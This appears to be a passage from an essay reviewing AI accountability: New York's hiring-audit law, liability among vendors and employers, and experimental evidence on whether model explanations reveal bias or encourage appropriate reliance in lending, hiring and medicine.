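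An independent party must check the records, because the duty holder has an interest in what they show. The forum also needs the power to demand evidence and to punish. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to the parliamentary committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks.

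### New York's audit law

As written, New York City's Local Law 144 has most of these parts. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the agency's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or select people for promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The agency can fine violators up to $1,500 a day.

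The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, exactly the minimum under the US regulators' 80% rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws would apply.

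A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers would. They found only 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors such as a human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, which might cost more than the fines.

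Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The quality was often poor. Auditors may use data from other employers that have the same tool, so an audit can contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. They may also use test data when real data is scarce. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

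Even a careful audit can miss a disparity that matters to applicants. For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and these are eight men and two women, the interview rate is 2% for women and 8% for men, a ratio of 0.25.

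Missing data is a bigger problem still. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example where the tool selected 40 of 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data were distributed across groups like everyone else.

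The enforcing agency did little about any of this. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller released an audit of the agency's first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. It reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

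Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring, because the law makes such evidence hard to find.

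Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

New York's record is evidence against the idea that publishing audits can replace enforcement. Applicants could not find the audits, and would often have learned nothing from the figures about the job they wanted. Because the city barely tried to hold anyone to account, its record does not show that accountability cannot work.

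### One hiring filter, three firms

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most employers license their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues note that employers and the auditors they hire usually don't have access to the vendor's system and training data.

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring filter on a large AI company's language model and rents the filter to an employer. The vendor's software sends each CV to the model and prompts it for a score out of 100. One applicant's CV gets 74. The vendor's software then subtracts 8 points for a 14-month gap in employment, and the employer sees a score of 66. The employer has set the pass mark at 70, so it rejects the applicant, who had been on parental leave.

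| Question | Who could answer it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| What were the final score and pass mark? | Employer | The settings on that day |
| Why 66 and not 74? | Vendor | The model's original score and the vendor's rules |
| What did the prompt ask for? | Vendor | The exact prompt |
| Which model produced the 74? | AI company, perhaps the vendor | Version history |
| Why did this CV get 74? | Possibly nobody | – |

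If the firms keep only the kind of logs that Piernot and Jankov describe, the employer, which has the legal duty, can show only that a CV went in and a score of 66 came out. If the vendor has kept the original score and its rules, anyone can see that the deduction was decisive, because 74 would have passed, and they don't need to understand the language model to see it. If the model itself had given the CV a 60, the same records would show that the problem arose in the model, but not why.

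The employer could demand these records in its contract with the vendor. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, issued a statement on AI liability under English law. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of deciding who is liable, with negligence law filling the gaps. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that existing English law can resolve most disputes, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

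The Joint Committee on Human Rights is much less satisfied. It found that the powerful companies which develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy it, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The two views are compatible, because courts may be able to enforce a contract that puts all the liability on the employer even if, as the committee complains, a small employer has little choice about signing it. Under such a contract, the employer in the example would pay for a deduction that the vendor designed.

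The committee wants every firm in the chain to have due diligence duties that depend on its role and how serious the risk is. It also wants a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and that no AI bill had appeared more than two years later.

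In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose public registers that give every AI system and operator an identifier, so that people can trace a product back through its suppliers. Regulators could then test a registered hiring tool automatically by sending it applications and recording its decisions, without telling the developer which applications to expect. These tests need only the tool's inputs and outputs, but Buckley and colleagues think outside auditors could confirm that a tool discriminates through a proxy only by seeing how the developer trained it.

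### Reasons for using a system and reasons for a result

Accountability includes a duty to justify one's conduct, which seems to require reasons. The employer can give reasons for much of its conduct without explaining what goes on inside the language model. It chose the filter, set the pass mark at 70 and decided how to handle complaints, and it can defend those choices with test results, figures for different groups and a comparison with its human recruiters. A regulator can judge that defence without knowing why a particular CV got 74. This fits Huang and Grote's view that justification concerns the use of the model as a whole.

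Those reasons are of little use to a tribunal looking at one rejection. "The filter is right 95% of the time" is a reason to use it, but this applicant may be among the other 5%. The tribunal could ask for a reconstruction like the one above, which would be enough if the fault lay in the vendor's deduction. It could also order a recruiter to read the CV and give reasons for a new decision. That would supply the justification that Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for, although the model would remain unexplained.

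The law could even make the employer pay for every wrong result, whatever the reason for it. The penalty would then not require an explanation, and the employer would have a strong incentive to find out what was going wrong. However, it can be hard to establish that a result was wrong. This is fairly easy for a false debt notice, but an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

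Some decisions are wrong because of the reason behind them. If an employer may reject an applicant for weak experience but not for having taken parental leave, the tribunal has to find out which of these led to the rejection. Here it could find the answer in the vendor's log. If the language model had marked the CV down for the same gap while producing its score, the tribunal could not establish this from a log of inputs and outputs. Someone could test for this by removing the gap from the CV and running the model again, provided the AI company still had that version.

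## Whether explanations reveal or reduce discrimination

Many researchers recommend explanations for tasks such as finding out whether parental leave kept someone from getting a job. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined 175 articles that link explanation to fairness and found seven recurring claims. Some of these claims concern showing people that a system is unfair, while others concern changing the system. Fairness in these claims may mean something measurable, such as equal approval rates, or people's own sense of what is fair.

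| What explanations supposedly do | Show or change? | Kind of fairness | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to achieve fairness in general | Unclear | Unspecified | An opaque model can pass a fairness test, and a readable one can be unfair |
| Let people report whether a model is fair | Show | Measured | A model that gives race no weight can still produce unequal results |
| Let people find the source of unfairness | Show | Measured | The answer depends on which definition of fairness they start from |
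| Let people reduce unfairness | Change | Measured | Making a model ignore race can make its results less fair |
| Help people judge whether a system is fair | Show | Perceived | Explanations can mislead, and the company usually chooses them |
| Make people feel that a system is fair | Change | Perceived | They may come to feel this about an unfair system |
| Let people act on their own idea of fairness | Change | Perceived | Common explanations do not tell them which decisions to overrule |

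Deck and colleagues found that the articles were generally optimistic, but often vague about how an explanation would improve fairness. They searched for articles in September 2022, before most of the experiments described below.

A lender's choice of explanation matters even if every explanation is true. It could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income, a clean record or a different postcode would have been enough for approval. Only the postcode explanation is likely to prompt a discrimination complaint, and the lender decides which explanation to send. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by John-Mathews indicating that providers have an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to expose unfairness. They also cite evidence that people judge a system's fairness mainly by whether they got the result they wanted.

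### What a low attribution for race can hide

Race is not an input to the loan formula, so a feature attribution method such as SHAP gives it no share of any score. Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups apply, and all earn €40,000 and have missed one payment. Ten people in group A and 60 in group B live in flagged postcodes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode: 5 points, refused | 10 | 60 |
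| Postcode not flagged: 25 points, approved | 90 | 40 |
| Share of the score attributed to race | 0 | 0 |

Group B's approval rate is 44% of group A's, far below the 80% below which US regulators suspect discrimination. For each refused applicant, SHAP attributes −10 points to the postcode, relative to a clean reference applicant. But the attributions don't show that most people in flagged postcodes belong to group B. To learn that, an analyst needs information from outside the model about where people live.

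Adding race as an input would not solve the problem. If race and postcode carry much the same information, a model trained on both could penalise only the postcode and make almost the same decisions. Developers can also exploit this overlap. Deck and colleagues cite work in which Dimanov and others made a sensitive input look less important while the model's results became more unequal.

A large attribution for race also doesn't show that a model approves the two groups at different rates. For example, suppose no applicants have missed payments and incomes are uniformly €10,000 lower in group B. If the lender adds 10 points for everyone in group B, the approval rates match, but race now has a substantial attribution. Whether the law allows this adjustment is a separate question.

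There can also be good reasons to take group membership into account. Deck and colleagues give the example of college entrance tests. Students with more money can pay for coaching and retake the exam, so two students with the same mark may have different prospects. A model that ignores their backgrounds will tend to underrate the poorer student.

An attribution can still help an analyst decide what to test. An analyst who notices the postcode penalty can rerun all 200 applications with the postcode flag switched off. Everyone then scores 25 and gets the loan, so the flag accounts for the whole gap. Finding the cause is harder if dozens of inputs each carry a little information about race, because none will stand out. Comparing approval rates would reveal the gap in either case, but not its cause.

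### Equal results from unequal reasoning

A model can also approve two groups equally often while judging them by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this procedural bias. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income.

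Suppose a lender gives group A 1 point for each €1,000 of income and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. Group B gets 1.2 points and loses 25. The pass mark is still 20.

| Applicant earning €50,000 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Points for income | +50 | +60 |
| One missed payment | −15 | −25 |
| Score | 35, approved | 35, approved |
| Score after a second missed payment | 20, approved | 10, refused |

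If every current applicant were like these two, a comparison of approval rates would show nothing wrong. The difference would appear only when people started to miss more payments.

Popoola and Sheppard define fair explanations by a condition called *conditional invariance*:

P(E | x, A = a) = P(E | x, A = b)

E is the explanation a person receives, x stands for their relevant characteristics, and A is their group. The condition must hold for every x and every pair of groups a and b, so among people who are alike in all relevant respects, each explanation must be equally common in every group. The lender above violates this because people with the same income and the same missed payment always get +50 and −15 in group A and +60 and −25 in group B.

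To apply the condition, someone must decide which inputs are relevant. Popoola and Sheppard exclude the protected trait and its proxies. If the postcode flag counts as relevant, the original loan formula passes, because people with the same income, payment record and postcode status get the same explanation whatever their race. If the flag counts as a proxy, the formula fails, because among people who earn €40,000 and have missed one payment, 10% of group A but 60% of group B would receive an explanation that mentions the postcode. So the definition does not determine whether the postcode is a legitimate reason, which is what the lender and the applicant disagree about.

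In the college example, if test marks count as relevant, a college would violate the condition by giving more credit for the same mark to students who could not afford coaching, even though it might be judging them more accurately. Yet a lender could satisfy the condition by sending everyone the same uninformative letter. Popoola and Sheppard therefore add other requirements, including that all groups should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and they note that no existing metric measures this.

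Balagopalan and colleagues found that an explanation method can be less accurate for one group than for another, so unequal explanations do not always come from an unequal model. Equal explanations do not prove that a model is fair, either. Popoola and Sheppard argue that a method which sees only inputs and outputs can never certify fair reasoning. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that behaves fairly on the cases the method tests and unfairly on real applicants. LIME is vulnerable to this because it tests artificial variants of an input, which a model might recognise. An auditor who submits applications that look just like real ones would be much harder to fool, so the proof is a stronger objection to particular ways of testing than to testing in general.

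### What reviewers do with explanations of single predictions

Many organisations rely on a person to review a model's advice and overrule it if it is discriminatory. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help such reviewers. The researchers analysed the decisions of 350 people who judged whether borrowers on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. The borrowers' profiles were mostly real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. They also made women more likely than men to be late payers in the training data, so the model favoured men. Participants who saw borrowers' universities did not see their genders, but some of the universities were women's colleges.

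In each set of ten profiles, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The table compares them with participants who saw only the prediction.

| Effect of the bar chart | Gender visible | University visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the system's fairness, on a five-point scale | Fell by 0.9 | No clear change |
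| Share of women accepted | Fell by 13 points | Fell by 7 points |
| Share of men accepted | No clear change | No clear change |

The charts helped people notice bias only when gender was visible, and decisions became less equal in both versions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions. Participants who saw the charts wrote, for example, that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The charts also increased measured accuracy, but the researchers had built the data so that women paid late more often, which meant that refusing women tended to count as correct.

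*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) found that some explanations had the opposite effect. In its experiment, 600 people decided whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. All participants got the same AI advice, which mislabelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

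One group saw only this advice. Another also saw highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty", and a third saw highlights from a model that used gendered words, such as "husband". Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of the women professors and 22% of the men for teachers. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while job-related highlights widened it. Yet accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups.

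The gendered highlights did not help participants recognise bad advice. People who saw them were more likely to overrule the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one. Participants who thought the system least fair overruled 52% of its advice, and those who thought it fairest overruled 31%, but the ratio of correct to incorrect overrulings was about the same. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore attribute the smaller gap to a change in who was affected by the errors. Participants also rated the system's fairness 2.5 out of 5 when they saw gendered words highlighted and 3.5 when they saw job-related ones, although the advice was identical.

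Differences in the explanations may be why visible gender led people to resist the bias in one experiment and go along with it in the other. A highlighted "husband" is obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, and participants who were shown gendered words were shown little else. In the loan study, gender was one bar alongside several plausible factors, such as the size of the loan, so people could dismiss it and still find reasons to refuse the loan. One participant wrote that the negatives "aside from gender" still pointed towards late payment. But the tasks and measures also differed, so this is only a guess.

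In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) looked at whether a biased system changes how people decide afterwards. Their 294 participants chose between two job candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 times with advice, and 20 times alone again. When a man and a woman competed, the advice always favoured the man for some participants and the woman for others. Half of the groups also received counterfactual explanations, for instance that the software would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. These explanations were plausible but false, because a higher score would not have changed advice that depended on the candidate's sex.

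Only eight participants reported noticing the bias, but the question was optional and open-ended, so others may have noticed it without saying so. Explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice. In the last 20 choices, however, people who had seen no explanations moved towards the software's bias, while those who had seen them moved away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations provoked a reaction against the software, but point out that this may only replace one bias with another. The result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but the researchers had not expected it, and it comes from the 130 participants who had compared equally qualified candidates both before and after the advice. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, explanations led people to decide less fairly even after the advice had stopped, according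 to Goyal and colleagues.

All of these participants were laypeople in the task. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with either fair or discriminatory advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no less likely to follow it when it was discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that fair advice reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people choosing candidates for interview also tended to copy simulated racial bias. Experience and a duty to review therefore don't seem to be enough, so the question is what else reviewers need to know.

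### Telling reviewers about the bias itself

One option is to tell people how biased the system is. After the first ten loan profiles, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model accepted women at about 65% of the men's rate, below the 80% rule of thumb. Some participants who had seen the applicants' universities also learned which ones were associated with women.

Among people who saw universities and bar charts, acceptance of women rose by 7 points when the disclosure gave only the figure and by 10 points when it also gave the information about universities. Neither disclosure clearly made decisions more equal among people who had no charts. People who received both charts and a disclosure decided no more equally than people who had received neither, so the disclosures may only have undone the harm from the charts. Practice could also explain some of the change, because everyone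 received a disclosure before judging the second set of profiles.

Telling people about a bias does not always persuade them to correct it. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for parole decisions. The 48 participants, who were not chosen for expertise, made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the system was supposedly biased against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. The researchers adapted real criminal records so that reoffending was equally common in every group. They simulated the advice, which was balanced across race and sex and right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

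Daish and colleagues conclude that decisions with the charts were significantly fairer than unaided ones, but only marginally fairer than decisions with balanced advice alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. For each participant, they measured the gap between groups without regard to its direction, and then averaged the gaps:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
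| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between races in parole denied | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Gap between races in accuracy | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap between sexes in accuracy | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The bottom row is calculated for an imaginary participant who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time. This person will still make more mistakes with one group by luck, and the gap is larger when there are fewer decisions. One extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points when there are four candidates from each group, but only 6 points when there are 16.

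The gaps in accuracy are therefore no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink in the same way. The gap between sexes also shrank about as much as the gap between races, although the charts concerned only ethnicity. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. Even so, their results are weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Participants reading the charts also identified the direction of the bias correctly only 60% of the time.

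There is still good reason to expect explanations of single predictions and reports on bias to affect reviewers differently. An explanation gives reasons for one prediction, and a reviewer who finds some of them sensible may become more willing to accept that prediction. Bias is usually a pattern across many decisions, so a single explanation can't show it. A report on that pattern gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the system's advice.

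But a report on the pattern does not show which people the system has misjudged. In the loan study, a reviewer who knew that the model accepted three of five men and two of five women could restore equality by accepting one more woman, but the report did not show which of the three rejected women would repay. An explanation might help with this choice if it showed that one rejection depended almost entirely on the applicant's having attended a women's college. This is a reason to provide both the report and explanations, though Goyal and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining them.

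A trial that could settle the matter would randomly assign professional reviewers to six groups, all judging the same number of past cases with known outcomes. The first five would receive advice from the same biased model:

- advice alone;
- advice with an explanation of each prediction;
- advice with a report on the model's bias;
- advice with both;
- advice with a general warning that AI can be biased.

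The warning would show whether a bias report does more than remind people to be careful. Some cases should involve a protected trait directly and others a proxy. The researchers should record which group each gap favours, so that random errors cancel out. They should also check whether reviewers overrule wrong advice more often than right advice. A final block of unaided decisions would test whether any effect lasts.

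If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across reviewers, about 250 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. Six groups would need about 1,500 reviewers, slightly more than Gaudeul and colleagues recruited.

The sixth group would get a corrected model and no explanations. A lender that can measure its model's bias well enough to report it may be able to reduce the bias directly. Goyal and colleagues note that this is not always possible, for instance when a company only rents access to someone else's model. If this group made the fairest decisions, explanations would be more useful to the people repairing the model than to those reviewing its advice.

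## Whether explanations help people trust AI only when they should

The recruiters and bankers who followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice trusted the AI when they should not have. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In theory, explanations prevent both mistakes, because a person who can see the AI's reasons can tell whether they make sense.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

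*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Experimenters usually measure both by asking people for a decision, showing them the AI's advice and then letting them change their decision.

Suppose a loan officer does this for 100 past applications, and the advice is right in 80 of them. The last three columns show how often the officer's final decision matches the advice, with no explanation and with two hypothetical kinds of explanation.

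| Advice | Officer's first decision | Cases | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Disagrees | 20 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong | Agrees | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

With no explanation, the officer rejects correct advice in 8 of the 20 cases where it conflicts with the officer's first decision, so under-reliance is 40%. The officer follows wrong advice in 6 of the 12 cases where it conflicts with the first decision, so over-reliance is 50%. Some researchers would also count the 8 cases where the officer and the AI make the same mistake, which would raise over-reliance to 14 of 20, or 70%, but the advice did not cause those mistakes.

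| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the advice | 86 | 93 | 87 |
| Under-reliance | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 79 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer follow the advice much more often but adds only one correct decision. The useful explanation adds seven correct decisions, although the officer follows the advice only once more than before. A researcher who recorded only how often people follow advice would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

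An experiment with no wrong advice cannot distinguish the two explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of appropriate reliance. An officer who accepted all the advice without reading it would get 80 decisions right, more than an officer given no explanation or a persuasive one. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the officer is only complying. That seems right, but compliance may be the best policy for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad.

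### Trust ratings

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The paper's estimate of this variation implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the system, the explanation and the people.

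The correlation cannot show whether the trust was deserved, because it does not account for whether the AI was right. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. The loan officer might rate the system just as highly after seeing persuasive explanations as after useful ones. A higher correlation would not necessarily be better, since good explanations should lower trust in a bad system. Atf and Lewis themselves advise designers to focus on making systems trustworthy, even if users do not immediately trust them.

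### Early experiments on decisions

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone would have done better in these experiments. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75% and the AI alone 87%. So anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results.

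Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance exam. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an exam answer.

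On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, and explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks. On the beer reviews and the exam, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, much as the persuasive explanation did in the loan example.

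Better explanations did not solve this. A researcher wrote the arguments for the exam questions by hand, including arguments for wrong answers. A skilled writer can make a wrong answer sound reasonable, and a language model can now do the same for any answer it gives.

Rudin proposes using only interpretable models, which let users see the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this avoids the problem. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

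The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, which made the prediction far too high. People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. On ordinary flats, people who saw a formula followed the model no more closely than the others, although following it would have improved their estimates.

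This may have happened because participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who knew the formula guessed a high number and may have stuck close to it. But the fourth experiment dropped this step, and seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

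The formula did help the researchers, who designed the misleading flats after seeing in it how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Reading a model may therefore help people who are looking for its faults, as it helped the pneumonia researchers, even if it doesn't help people who use the model to price flats.

### Doctors with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states on written patient cases. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% from its baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when the model was systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

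The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood such an image had good reason to ignore the prediction. The experiment therefore suggests that a clue in the explanation is not enough to prevent misplaced trust, at least among clinicians working through a series of cases.

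More recent medical evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

However, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations helped laypeople reading radiology reports. In some tasks where both their unaided answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation led them to the right answer. These tasks correspond to the 8 loan cases where the officer and the AI make the same mistake. An explanation can apparently make people reconsider their own reasoning as well as the AI's, and researchers miss this benefit if they look only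 at cases where the person and the AI disagree.

### Explanations from language models

People might find an AI system they can question more helpful than a single chart, which can't cover everything they want to know about an applicant. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw 11 facts about an applicant, made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their decision. Some explored explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard. Others asked for them in a chat, and in one version of the chat a language model answered questions in fluent text.

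People who used the chat understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more than people who used the dashboard. But both groups over-relied on the AI, and the language model made this worse. According to He and colleagues, the over-reliance comes from an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. If they are right, participants' feeling that they had questioned the system thoroughly may have contributed to it.

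In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 software developers decide whether to accept changes to real code. A language model recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Developers saw the recommendation alone, the recommendation with review comments, or both with further explanations beside the relevant lines of code. They trusted the fullest version most (3.99 out of 5), but agreed with the model most often when it gave review comments without the further explanations (89%).

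Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations led developers to question the AI more. This would be an improvement if they questioned it mainly when it was wrong, but we can't tell that from agreement rates. The language model also wrote the fuller explanations after making its recommendation, so they may not have been its reasons for it. The clearest lesson is that studies should measure stated trust and reliance separately, since the system people said they trusted most was not the one they followed most.

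### Why explanations persuade

People may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which explanations from other people made listeners agree even when the explanations were wrong. Fluent text could strengthen this effect, because people who write or speak fluently about a subject often know it well.

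Another possibility is that people over-rely on AI mainly because they don't think its explanations are worth the effort of checking, rather than because they reason poorly. In the beer-review task, each correct answer earned 5 cents. Since the AI was right 84% of the time, someone who caught all its mistakes would earn, on average, only 0.8 cents more per review than someone who always agreed with it. The researchers added bonuses for scores above 90% to give people a reason to try harder. A loan officer with a queue of applications may have no such bonus.

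The book review results in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit the second account slightly better. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. But participants also learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have noticed that the AI was making silly mistakes and stopped relying on it.

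If checking takes too much effort, an explanation should make the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI advises refusing a loan because the applicant's stated income is wrong. A chart showing "income: −10" gives the officer nothing to check, whereas a link to the relevant line of a payslip lets the officer confirm the discrepancy in seconds. The link would be useful even if it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. However, many of the decisions people want explained are predictions, such as whether an applicant will default next year, which no document can confirm.

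### Remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice makes them look at the case for themselves. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Under these conditions, seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. But He and colleagues also asked for a decision first, and their participants still over-relied on the AI. Deciding first may help people notice an unusual case without giving them the confidence to stand by their own judgement.

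A warning can direct attention more precisely. In the fourth flat-price experiment, some participants saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and people who saw the formula no longer did clearly worse than the rest. A lender could similarly flag applicants unlike those in its training data, although such a flag would probably have missed the asthma problem.

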